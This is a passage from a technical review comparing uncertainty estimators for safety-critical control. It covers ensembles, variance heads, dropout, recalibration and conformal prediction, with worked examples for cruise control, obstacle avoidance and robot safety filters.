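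Later tests found that the two estimates are often correlated. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), their rank correlation reached 91% for one model. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports that the usual Gaussian loss correlates them more strongly than its own method does, with a strong negative correlation on building energy-efficiency data. Some correlation is natural. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that training data usually represent very noisy cases less well, so model uncertainty is also higher for them.

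*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) also shows that, without assumptions about the data, a model trained on one label per input can learn only the total uncertainty. To separate noise from epistemic uncertainty, it needs two independent labels for the same input. Suppose a lead car is only a black pixel in the image, and the first label gives its distance as 21 m. A model that has learned the range of possible distances for such images would not change its prediction for the second label. A model trained without such images would move its prediction towards 21 m, and the size of that change measures its epistemic uncertainty.

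Defenders of adding the parts can reply that a safety margin needs only the total to be right. If the two values in the example were swapped, making the noise deviation 0.68 m and the disagreement 0.8 m, the lower bound would still be 16.27 m. Engineers can check the total by counting how often the true distance falls below the bound. The split between noise and disagreement is much harder to check because, as *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, existing data sets do not normally include the true noise level.

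This reply is convincing for familiar images, where a wrong split between noise and disagreement does no harm if the total is calibrated. It is weaker for unfamiliar images, because errors in the two terms may not cancel. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) found that a model's systematic bias was often larger than its estimated epistemic uncertainty and largely unrelated to it. Neither term in the formula accounts for an error that all members share.

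An unreliable noise estimate can also spoil the total. Suppose five members make the same predictions as before, from 17.0 to 19.0 m, but the vehicle is now a fire truck. The variance heads could output 0.29, 0.8 or 2.17 m:

| Noise deviation for the truck | Lower bound from the sum | Lower bound from noise alone | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 m | 16.8 m | 17.5 m | 0.16 |
| 0.8 m | 16.3 m | 16.7 m | 0.58 |
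| 2.17 m | 14.3 m | 14.4 m | 0.91 |

With the smallest noise estimate, the car proceeds under the sum even though the members disagree as much as before. A controller like UPSi, with a threshold of 0.9 for G, would not rely on the model in the first two rows. In the third, G passes, but the noise alone is enough to make the car slow down. The two-part rule therefore stops the car in all three cases.

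The third row is a problem if the car also has to decide whether to hand over control. Rain would blur the image even for a network trained on it, so slowing down is a sensible response. An unfamiliar vehicle is a better reason to alert the driver, because the network's error bar may be wrong. With G at 0.91, the controller would treat the truck as an ordinary noisy image and keep control. The disagreement score of Kim and colleagues has the same weakness because it measures disagreement relative to the learned noise. For these five predictions, the score would be 1.28 with a noise deviation of 0.2 m but only 0.29 with 0.8 m. A limit on the members' spread in metres would avoid this weakness.

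*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate parts of the network for the two estimates, training one on prediction error and the other on lasting ambiguity in the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. For distance estimation, training on label ambiguity would require several true distances for images that look the same, but an ordinary recorded drive supplies only one per image.

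## The case for recalibrating any estimator on held-out data

No training set contains the correct standard deviation for an image, so every estimator has to infer it indirectly. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2025), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, call their own ensemble's variance "heuristic" for this reason. On this view, a higher raw uncertainty estimate suggests a larger error, but labelled images kept out of training are needed to determine how large.

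The argument applies equally to the sum of learned noise and disagreement. CLEAR already fits two weights on held-out data, but a single number can be enough to correct the overall width.

### A single scaling factor

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor s. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, choose the s that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out set. With N held-out errors eᵢ and predicted deviations σᵢ, this means minimising

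N·log s + (1/(2s²))·Σ (eᵢ/σᵢ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s² = (1/N)·Σ (eᵢ/σᵢ)²

The best factor, s, is therefore the root mean square of the errors, each divided by its predicted deviation. Suppose these ratios are −0.5, 1.0, 1.5, −2.0 and 2.5 for five held-out images. Their squares average 2.75, so s is 1.66. A predicted deviation of 0.8 m becomes 1.33 m. For a predicted gap of 18 m, the one-sided 95% lower bound drops from 16.68 m to 15.82 m, so a car that needs 16.5 m of clearance now slows down.

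Scaling leaves the predicted distances and the ranking of the images by uncertainty unchanged. It is hard to overfit because it fits only one number, and Levi and colleagues found that on large image collections it calibrated about as well as much more complex methods. But the controller still multiplies the corrected deviation by 1.645, which assumes Gaussian errors. If the network makes rare but very large errors, the lower bound can be wrong even when the deviation is right on average.

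### Recalibration curves

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct each probability level separately:

1. For each held-out image, calculate the predicted probability that the distance is no greater than the true one.
2. For each level p, count the share of held-out images for which this probability is at most p.
3. Fit a curve that never decreases to these pairs of stated and observed shares.
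4. For a new image, use the curve to convert stated probabilities into observed ones.

In the paper's example, only 80 of 100 true values lie below their predicted 95% quantiles, so the method relabels that quantile as 80%. A controller needs the reverse conversion, from a target risk to the predicted quantile that gives it. If 12% of the true gaps fall below their predicted 5% quantiles and 5% fall below their predicted 1% quantiles, the controller must use the predicted 1% quantile to get a real risk of 5%. For a predicted gap of 18 m with a standard deviation of 0.8 m, the lower bound is 16.14 m. The recalibration curve can also correct errors that lean to one side, which scaling the standard deviation by a single factor can't.

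Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight small data sets with 194 to 8,192 examples. They measured calibration error as the sum of squared differences between stated and observed shares. For an approximately Bayesian neural network, recalibration lowered the error on all eight, including from 0.205 to 0.017 on one and from 0.163 to 0.065 on another. The recalibrated network was also better calibrated than a deep ensemble and concrete dropout on every data set. Neither the ensemble nor the dropout network was recalibrated, so this is evidence for recalibration, not against those two estimators. For linear regression, recalibration slightly raised the error on two of the eight data sets.

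Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, later built recalibration into the training procedure itself.

### Split conformal prediction

A recalibration curve becomes accurate only with enough held-out data. Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any number of held-out examples and any error distribution. For a lower bound on a gap, the engineer calculates a score for each of n held-out images:

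score = (predicted distance − true distance)/predicted deviation

The score is positive when the network overestimates the gap, which is the dangerous error. If ε is the accepted risk, the engineer sorts the scores in ascending order and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This value, q, replaces the Gaussian factor, so the lower bound becomes μ − q·σ.

With 99 held-out images and a risk of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. Suppose it is 2.4. The five networks that predicted gaps between 17.0 and 19.0 m had a mean of 18 m and a disagreement of 0.68 m, so the lower bound is 18 − 2.4 × 0.68 = 16.37 m. With the Gaussian factor the bound was 16.88 m and the car would have proceeded, but now it slows down. The interval has no separate noise term, but the held-out errors include the noise, which makes q larger and widens the interval.

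The guarantee follows from counting. There are 100 scores, including the new image's. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, whatever network is used. The data must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the cases would not change their joint probability, but they need not be independent.

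The position also sets the minimum number of held-out examples, which is 19 for a risk of 5% and 999 for a risk of 0.1%. With exactly 999 examples, the bound at 0.1% risk depends only on the largest overestimate.

The 95% is an average over all the held-out sets the engineer might have collected. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) notes that the true coverage with any one set can be higher or lower, and gives the formula for how much it varies. With 99 examples, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about one set in 40 gives true coverage below 90%. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.2 points.

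### Why the estimator still matters

If recalibration can give any estimator the right coverage, the choice of estimator might seem unimportant. But it determines where the intervals are wide and where they are narrow. Suppose half of all images are clear, with a true error deviation of 0.4 m, and half are rainy, with 1.6 m. One estimator predicts the same deviation for every image, and another predicts the correct one. After recalibration, both have 95% coverage overall:

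| Estimator | Image | Margin | Coverage | Lower bound for a predicted gap of 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same deviation for all | Clear | 2.05 m | almost 100% | 15.95 m |
| Same deviation for all | Rainy | 2.05 m | 90% | 15.95 m |
| Correct deviation | Clear | 0.66 m | 95% | 17.34 m |
| Correct deviation | Rainy | 2.63 m | 95% | 15.37 m |

With the first estimator, the car slows down needlessly on clear days, and in rain the estimator's lower bound is wrong twice as often as intended. The second estimator's intervals are narrower on average (a margin of 1.64 m instead of 2.05 m), and they widen when the errors are larger.

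Levi and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme case, in which random widths pass Kuleshov and colleagues' test perfectly. In their example, the true values follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the network always predicts zero, with a width equal to the absolute value of an independent standard Gaussian number. The true value divided by the width then follows a standard Cauchy distribution. If the network outputs a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with this width as its scale, exactly the right share of true values lies below each predicted quantile, although the widths contain no information about the errors.

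Levi and colleagues' stricter definition requires that, among all cases with the same predicted standard deviation σ, the mean squared error equals σ². To check this, an engineer sorts the cases by σ, divides them into groups and compares the predicted with the actual error in each group. Random values of σ fail because every group has the same actual error. A constant σ passes, so Levi and colleagues also report how much σ varies between cases.

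Kuleshov and colleagues recommended checking sharpness as well as calibration, because calibration alone is insufficient. Checking sharpness catches the constant width in the table, but average sharpness doesn't show whether the narrow intervals belong to the images with smaller errors. Levi and colleagues' grouped comparison is therefore the better check for a controller.

### A conformal cruise controller

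Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky's 2025 paper adds conformal prediction to the ensemble-based cruise controller of 2024. It uses three networks with variance heads instead of six, trained on 29,580 pairs of images, again of a single saloon car at noon in clear weather. It uses another 10,000 pairs to set the factor q. The score is the absolute error divided by the ensemble's standard deviation, so underestimates of distance widen the interval too. If errors in both directions are equally common, a two-sided 95% interval gives a one-sided level of 97.5%, which is more cautious than necessary.

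The three networks take 14 ms per estimate on a desktop graphics card, and the planner takes less than 0.1 ms. This weakens the objection that ensembles are too slow, at least for small networks. Removing most of the weights in the final layers reduced memory use from 44 to 33 MB and raised the average error by only 1 cm.

The new controller also corrects a flaw in the 2024 formulas, which treated errors in gap and speed as independent. Li and colleagues now add interval widths instead of variances. If the intervals for two successive gaps both contain the true gaps, the interval for the relative speed must contain the true relative speed. If each gap interval misses with probability at most ε, the chance that at least one misses is at most 2ε. The plan as a whole therefore holds with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 90% for 95% gap intervals.

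Adding widths produces large margins. If both gap estimates have a deviation of 0.8 m and are one second apart, the half-width of the predicted gap, before multiplying by q, is 2.4 m after one second, 4.0 m after two and 5.6 m after three. With q = 2, the margin at three seconds is 11.2 m. Since the controller requires a gap of 10 m, the planned gap would have to be at least 21.2 m, but the lead car is only a black pixel beyond 20 m.

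Li and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the planner choose q, balancing a larger q against comfort and speed. The planner then counts how many held-out scores are no larger than q and uses the count to report a lower limit on the probability of safety. If 9,000 of the 10,000 scores are no larger than q, this limit is 80%. If no plan achieves even q = 0, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The reported 80% is less certain than it looks. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for a risk level fixed in advance, but here the planner picks the level after processing the current images, and it has to pick a small q when the gap is short or the ensemble is uncertain. The 80% is also calculated across all kinds of held-out cases, while the driver needs the figure for cases like the present one. Finally, the proof assumes that the lead vehicle keeps a constant speed. If it brakes at 3 m/s²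 for three seconds, the gap ends up 13.5 m shorter than planned, which is more than the whole margin.

In one test drive under the training conditions, the 80% intervals covered the true gap well, although Li and colleagues don't report how many contained it. The intervals became wider at night, in heavy rain and when the researchers altered pixels to mislead the networks. Conformal prediction multiplies the ensemble's standard deviation by a constant, q, calculated from the fixed held-out set, so the widening came from the standard deviation. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover those changed conditions.

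In the driving experiment, the car started too close, braked hard and reached a safe distance within two seconds. No run used the same controller without conformal prediction, so the experiment shows that the two can work together but not that recalibration made the car safer.

### Margins around obstacles

*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) compares path planning with and without a conformal margin. Its robot balances on a ball and moves among obstacles that turn and change speed unpredictably, while the planner assumes that each obstacle will keep its current velocity. In 30 random scenarios with two obstacles each, the robot collided seven times without the margin, by up to 9 cm. It never collided when conformal prediction enlarged the obstacles according to earlier prediction errors.

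The margin also made the detour longer. The median clearance was 28 cm, compared with 13 cm for a planner that knew where the obstacles would go. The planner also had to relax its safety constraint at about 5% of replanning steps, mostly when an enlarged region grew faster than the constraint allowed. The comparison supports having a margin, but a fixed margin of similar size might have prevented the same collisions.

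The score can be any measure of error. In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), the score is the smallest factor by which a perceived obstacle must grow to cover all its true surface points. *From Prediction Uncertainty to Conformalized Distance Fields for Safe Motion Planning* calibrates the whole map of distances to obstacles at once, instead of a single combined error. This gives a lower bound on the distance at every point on the map, so the bound applies to any path the planner chooses.

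### Calibrated alarms

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold at which a controller should stop relying on the network. SODA-MPC, which Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2025) present in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, uses an ensemble to predict where a pedestrian will walk. It raises an alarm when the variance among the members' predictions, measured in the direction in which they disagree most, exceeds a threshold calibrated on held-out recordings of real pedestrians.

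The car avoids the ensemble's average predicted path below the threshold, and switches above it to avoiding every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed. At 2 m/s, that is anywhere within 6 m after three seconds. In simulated crossings, SODA-MPC was safer and completed more journeys than two other conformal controllers that did not switch.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, as with Kim and colleagues' threshold, so the alarm may still miss unfamiliar movements. If all ensemble members predict the same wrong path, the car follows the ordinary plan.

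*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a similar threshold earlier in the decision. The robot predicts the results of its actions with a world model, a network that forecasts a compressed version of what the cameras will show. A safety filter replaces actions that would lead to a failure. It treats any prediction with ensemble disagreement above the threshold as a failure, so the robot avoids unfamiliar situations.

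In 1,000 simulated runs, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one:

| Filter | Failures | Unfinished runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Known failures and entropy-based disagreement | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Known failures and variance of the mean predictions | 18% | 28% | 54% |

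The last two filters use thresholds set in the same way on the same held-out data, yet the robot finished its task much more often with one than with the other. This is good evidence that the choice of score still matters after calibration. The entropy-based score subtracts the noise that the ensemble members predict, which Seo and colleagues believe makes the filter less cautious where outcomes are merely noisy.

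They also tested other thresholds on a simple simulated car. The calibrated threshold correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states correctly identified to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states correctly identified to 85%. Guessing the threshold would be risky.

One run in five with the arm still failed. As Seo and colleagues acknowledge, a prediction can be familiar and still be wrong.

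### Calibrated safety values

Tabbara and colleagues recalibrate a network's estimate of a more abstract quantity, a safety value. This is roughly the smallest margin to a collision that a car would have from now on if a backup controller took over, so a positive value means the backup can keep the car safe. The score is how much the network overestimates this value, or zero if it underestimates it. Subtracting the conformal quantile from the estimate gives a lower bound, and the backup takes over when that bound is zero or less.

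One test of calibration used a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with traffic ahead and an oncoming car. The ordinary controller ignored the other vehicles and crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Five separately trained networks, each calibrated on 10,000 states at a risk of 6%, reduced this rate to between 2% and 22%. The network with the smallest errors needed a correction of only 0.87, so it had the narrowest interval, and it also had the fewest violations. The worst network needed a correction of 2.37.

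An ensemble of all five had violations in 4% of runs, close to the best member's rate. That is useful when engineers don't know in advance which network is best. But the ensemble lets the ordinary controller continue if any member's lower bound is positive, and picking the highest of five bounds favours members that overestimate safety. Each bound holds with 94% probability, but the chance that all five hold may be as low as 70%.

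### Dependent frames and different conditions

Because successive video frames share much of their error, 10,000 frames from 20 drives may contain little more information than 20 independent examples. If none of those drives included rain, more frames from them would not help recalibrate the estimator for rain.

Tabbara and colleagues solve this by taking one state from each simulated run. Seo and colleagues give each run one score, the level of disagreement that only a small share of the run's steps exceed, and then take the conformal quantile of these scores. If that share and the share of runs allowed above the quantile are both 5%, at least 95% of new runs in familiar conditions would have no more than 5% of their steps flagged.

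*JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses the largest error in each run, divided by its expected size, so that one interval covers every step of a plan. This interval holds for the whole plan 95% of the time. Three separate 95% intervals for one, two and three seconds ahead are only guaranteed to all hold 85% of the time. All these methods need many separate drives, so an engineer would have to record 99 drives for the example with 99 scores, instead of a few minutes of video.

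Even independent examples don't help if they come from the wrong conditions. Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ELLIPSE*, show how large this effect can be. Their four-legged robot climbs stairs using a network that predicts the next five points on its path, with an uncertainty region around each. They used recalibration curves to make regions that should contain the true point 90% of the time. The held-out data came from two staircases and the test runs from two others. Some versions also used artificial views from positions beside the demonstrated path:

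| Training data | Held-out data | Actual coverage | Area of the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 49–73% | 0.06–0.69 m² |
| Demonstrations | With artificial views | 73–91% | 0.22–1.52 m² |
| With artificial views | With artificial views | 84–92% | 0.10–0.88 m² |

The ranges cover the five points. In the first row, the demonstrations were too clean, so a robot that drifts off the path sees the stairs from positions that neither the training nor the held-out data contain. More varied held-out data improved coverage by enlarging the regions. Better training data improved coverage for most points and made the regions smaller, which recalibration alone could not do.

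A controller can create the same problem by reacting to its own intervals. Wider intervals make a car brake earlier, so it meets different situations from those in the held-out data. Tabbara and colleagues observed this when they lowered the accepted risk. The backup controller took over sooner, but violations did not fall steadily. They attribute this to the small number of runs and to the backup having trained mainly on situations close to danger, so that it sometimes behaved badly when it took over far from it. The network with the largest correction triggered the backup most readily and had by far the most violations.

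Their remedy is a second test, in which they run the finished controller from N new starting points, count the k runs with a violation and calculate a distribution for the true safety rate. From 50 runs with two violations, an engineer could be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 12%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without any violation, and these would have to be repeated whenever the controller changed. This is still the most convincing of the guarantees because it covers the behaviour of the whole system, although it holds only for starting points like those tested.

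Other researchers try to account for the change when they calibrate. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, calibrate a robot's perception so that the guarantee still holds when the robot visits different states. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, plan with a robust form of conformal prediction for environments that differ from the held-out ones. Robust methods generally need a limit on how different the new conditions can be, and nobody knows that limit in advance for a fire truck in heavy rain.

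### Adaptive conformal methods

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects the intervals during operation. In the standard version, by Gibbs and Candès, the controller updates its risk level after every case:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + η·(ε − missₜ)

Here ε is the target risk, η is a small step size, and missₜ is 1 if the true distance fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, one miss lowers the level from 5% to 4.05%, which widens the next interval. Each success raises the level by 0.05 percentage points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 5%, even if conditions change and the data are not exchangeable.

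Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this to learned safety values. Their filter switches to the backup controller when the range of possible values includes unsafe ones, and adjusts that range after each observed error. In two simulated environments, it had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations. Huriot and colleagues call what the method provides a "soft safety guarantee", because it limits only how often the ranges are wrong over the long run.

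Dangerous periods can occur even when the long-run miss rate is acceptable. A controller that replans every half second makes 7,200 decisions an hour. A miss rate of 5% allows 360 misses, and these could all occur in the same three minutes behind one unfamiliar truck. The intervals widen only after the first misses, which may be too late if the car is already braking hard.

The method also needs the true value after each decision. For predicted movements this is easy to get, because the robot can observe where the obstacle went a few seconds later. Planners such as the one in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) can therefore adjust their safety bounds during operation. True distances are harder to get, because the next camera image only yields another estimate.

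Dong and colleagues gave an online conformal method the true path points during the stair tests. Even when it started from the clean demonstrations, its coverage was 86–88%, compared with 49–73% for the fixed curve. But on a real staircase, a person would have to label those points while the robot was climbing. A car could compare its camera estimates with radar instead, but if the radar fails, the car loses this feedback just when it has to rely on the camera alone.

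## Do the intervals contain the true distance?

Comparisons made under equal conditions support two expectations fairly well. Supporters of the variance head expect the intervals from an ensemble without such heads to miss the true distance far too often where data are plentiful and noisy, because the ensemble's members agree there. Supporters of recalibration expect the raw intervals from every method to have the wrong width. Results are mixed for the expectation, held by supporters of ensembles, that several networks do better than one.

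### A curve with known noise

Ataei and Dhiman compared the estimators on the curve

y = x³/5 − x + ε

where the noise ε is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.29. The 513 training points lay between −2.5 and −0.75 and between 0.75 and 2.5. The 1,000 test points came from the whole range between −3 and 3, so about 42% of them fell in the gap in the middle or just beyond the ends.

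Every network had four hidden layers of ten tanh units. The plain ensemble had five members, and dropout silenced 20% of the units in each of five passes. Neither of these two methods had a variance head. The calibration errors and the mean squared errors of the predictions were:

| Method | Calibration error, familiar inputs | Calibration error, unfamiliar inputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
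| Plain ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 | 0.097 |
| MC dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 | 0.137 |
| Variance head | 0.114 | 0.261 | 0.263 |
| Separate error predictor | 0.067 | 0.238 | 0.107 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| Variance head and anchored ensemble | 0.122 | 0.199 | 0.239 |
| Error predictor and anchored ensemble (DADEE) | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| Gaussian process | 0.069 | 0.152 | 0.093 |

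The plain ensemble's score of 0.544 on familiar inputs is close to the worst possible result, since intervals of zero width would score about 0.58. If all its intervals were equally wide and centred on the true curve, a score of 0.544 would imply a predicted standard deviation of about 0.017 instead of 0.29. Its 95% intervals would then contain only about 7% of the test points. The same calculation for dropout gives a standard deviation of about 0.15 and 60% coverage.

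None of the methods could score zero, because the intervals assume Gaussian noise and the real noise is uniform. Even a method that knew the exact standard deviation would score about 0.08, and its 95% intervals would contain every point. The scores of 0.066 to 0.069 in the table are therefore about as good as Gaussian intervals can get on this curve.

Ataei and Dhiman conclude that methods based on disagreement are accurate only outside the training range, and learned variances only inside it. Their scores only partly support this. The learned variance was better calibrated than the plain ensemble and dropout both inside and outside that range. The anchored ensemble beat it outside the range, but so did the error predictor, which does not use disagreement. The anchored ensemble's good results there seem to come more from its anchors than from disagreement.

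The variance head's calibration came with a loss of accuracy. Its root mean square error was 0.51, compared with 0.31 for the ensemble, so calibrated intervals around its predictions would have to be about 65% wider. A car using such an estimator would slow down more often than necessary. The error predictor avoids this because it does not change the predicted mean.

Calibration error can also miss dangerous cases. On unfamiliar inputs, the error predictor had a slightly lower calibration error than the variance head (0.238 against 0.261), but its negative log-likelihood was 5.43, against 1.79 for the head, so its intervals must have been far too narrow at some points. All these results come from a single smooth curve with one input, and the scores have no error bars.

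### A crash simulation

Chavare trained networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier. The data came from 90 simulations that varied the thicknesses of the beam's two parts, with 85 used for training and five for testing. The comparison used one point on the front of the beam, which moves about 180 mm, at 101 time steps per run. Each band extended two standard deviations on either side of the prediction, so it should have contained the simulated displacement about 95% of the time.

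The intervals from ten separately trained networks contained the true distance 42.2% of the time and were 7.65 mm wide on average. Those from a single network with concrete dropout, which learns its own dropout rates, contained it 100% of the time and were wider, at 14.15 mm on average.

The ensemble was more accurate, with a mean error of 2.89% against 4.50%. Its advantage may be larger, because 2.89% is the average of the ten networks' separate errors. Averaging their predictions before computing the error can't give a larger error, and usually gives a smaller one.

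Calibrated 95% bands should miss about 25 of the 505 test values, but the dropout bands, which Chavare calls well calibrated, missed none. Either the bands are too wide or they were not tested enough. The test was very small because errors at successive time steps are closely related: a prediction that is 3 mm off at one step will be about 3 mm off at the next. In the extreme case, the 505 values amount to only five independent tests. Calibrated bands would contain the true distance in all five 77% of the time, and bands with a true coverage of only 55% would do so 5% of the time.

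The ensemble's failure is clearer, although it also rests on five runs:

| Test run | Thickness of the first part | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble band width | Dropout band width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.70 mm | 5% | 2.43 mm | 14.49 mm |
| 37 | 2.00 mm | 6% | 3.67 mm | 14.33 mm |
| 83 | 2.62 mm | 65% | 10.01 mm | 15.27 mm |
| 33 | 2.77 mm | 67% | 11.09 mm | 14.12 mm |
| 5 | 2.79 mm | 67% | 11.06 mm | 12.56 mm |

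In runs 16 and 37, nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly and shared the same error. In the other three, most of the width came from the tenth network, whose training had gone badly and whose error was 6.69%, compared with about 2.5% for the rest. If nine networks agree and one differs by 9 mm, the band is 10.8 mm wide. The ensemble's better coverage in these runs was thus largely the result of one failed training run. (The listed thicknesses for the same three runs exceed the stated maximum of 2.6 mm, so they may also be less familiar than the other two.)

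Variance heads could probably have learned roughly the right interval width and covered much of the error that the networks shared, even though the simulations contain no random noise. A variance head learns the size of the errors on the training data, whatever their cause. For the nine good networks, the error on the training data (about 2.2%) was nearly as large as the error on new runs (about 2.5%).

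### How much variance heads change

These two results appear to contradict two studies that favour ensembles, but in both of those studies every network in the ensemble also predicted a variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensemble had a better likelihood than dropout on eight of ten data sets. In a regression benchmark in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for uncertainty estimation, deep ensembles performed best among the ensemble methods.

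Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, tested the effect of this difference directly. They estimated the amount of plant matter in a Colombian forest from satellite data, using laser measurements from space as the true values. They trained the same five-network ensemble once with squared error and once with variance heads and the likelihood loss. The shares of true values within one, two and three predicted standard deviations were:

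| Method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian | 68.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| Ensemble without variance heads | 41.8% | 69.8% | 82.3% |
| Ensemble with variance heads | 71.4% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| MC dropout | 24.1% | 52.8% | 73.1% |

Adding variance heads brought the share of true values within two standard deviations most of the way to its target. This is the best evidence that the lack of variance heads explains much of the conflict between results, although the predicted quantity was not a distance and the comparison does not include interval widths. The ensemble without variance heads also beat dropout in this comparison, whereas dropout was better calibrated on familiar inputs on Ataei and Dhiman's curve. Without variance heads, neither method is reliably better than the other.

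Even with variance heads, slightly too many true distances lay within one of the ensemble's predicted standard deviations and too few within two or three, so large errors were more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor would correct the coverage at one of these levels but worsen it at another. A controller's 95% bound should therefore be set from the held-out errors at that level, as in conformal prediction.

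### When variance heads fail

A variance head does not guarantee good coverage, as Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They compared six methods on five data sets, and all the networks had variance heads. For every training set size they drew 50 random training sets and trained each method on all of them. One data set, Kin8nm, comes from a simulated robot arm, and the task is to predict the distance from the arm's tip to a target. The average coverage of the 90% intervals was:

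| Training examples | One network with a head | Ensemble | MC dropout | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 42% | 41% | 93% |
| 200 | 2% | 57% | 69% | 90% |
| 500 | 20% | 69% | 85% | 90% |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the single network's poor results to a predicted variance that collapses during training. With nearly 5,000 weights, the networks could memorise all 500 examples. When the predicted variances collapse, the only uncertainty left in an ensemble is the disagreement between its networks. Dropout probably did better because randomly removing units during training makes memorisation harder. Young and Keshav had more than 140,000 measurements, which may be why their variance heads worked so much better.

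The ranking is different on other data. With 100 training examples from Yacht, a data set on the resistance of boat hulls, the ensemble's coverage was 89% and dropout's was 76%. On a third data set, about the energy efficiency of buildings, the better method depended on the number of training examples. Zhan and colleagues scored the whole predicted distribution and calculated that the probability that dropout was better on average was almost 100% with 50 training examples and 2% with 200.

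Even conformal prediction had coverage well below 90% on two data sets. It was 59% on the concrete-strength data with 500 training examples and 71% on the boat-hull data with 100. These figures are averages over 50 training sets, so chance can't explain such large shortfalls if the test cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. The test cases in these two data sets probably differed from the rest of the data, so the other methods' results on them may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs.

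Small studies also produce noisy coverage figures. On artificial data with 50 training examples, dropout's coverage varied between training sets with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues consider coverage an unreliable score when there are fewer than 100 training examples, and Chavare had only 85. A second set of 85 simulations might have given noticeably different figures, though hardly enough to close a gap of 58 points.

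### Coverage and width together

The same study reports coverage and width on its artificial data, where the noise depends on the input. With 500 training examples, the ensemble's 90% intervals had 56% coverage and an average width of 0.44. The dropout intervals had 84% coverage and a width of 0.78. Dropout looks much safer, but its wider intervals make it look much less precise than the ensemble.

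Rescaling the intervals would remove most of this difference. If the errors are roughly Gaussian relative to the predicted widths, the ensemble's intervals would have to be 2.12 times as wide to contain the true distance 90% of the time, and dropout's 1.17 times as wide. The average width would then be about 0.92 for the ensemble and 0.90 for dropout. After one such correction on held-out data, an engineer would have little reason to choose between the two on width.

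Comparing raw coverage can exaggerate the differences between estimators. Azizi and colleagues make a fairer comparison by calibrating every method to the same coverage before comparing interval widths. Chavare's five test runs are too few for this calibration, because a 95% conformal interval needs at least 19 independent cases.

The raw width of dropout intervals also depends on settings the engineer chooses. *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (2025) describes adjusting the dropout rate to trade width against coverage. Ataei and Dhiman fixed the rate at 0.2 and used five passes, which on average underestimate the spread. Chavare used 50 passes and let the network learn its rates, which all started at 0.10 and ended between 0.08 and 0.14. A different starting value or regulariser weight might have led to different rates and widths. The 100% coverage and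 the poor calibration on the curve are both results for one configuration of dropout.

### Distances from camera images

Sudhakar and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten networks, dropout and a single network for estimating depth from one camera, and gave every network a variance head. They trained the networks on one collection of indoor images and tested them on 100 sequences from another. Dropout barely improved the negative log-likelihood, from 4.10 for the single network to 3.87, while the ensemble improved it to 1.33.

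The three methods were almost equal on another measure, the average gap between the stated and observed share of true depths below each predicted quantile. The gap was 18 percentage points for the ensemble and 19 for the other two. Intervals of zero width around unbiased predictions would have a gap of 25 points, so all three were badly calibrated. The ensemble probably avoided some of the worst overconfident errors, which affect the likelihood most, but still got the overall distribution wrong. This comparison is the closest of these to using a robot's camera, but it doesn't include the coverage or width of any interval.

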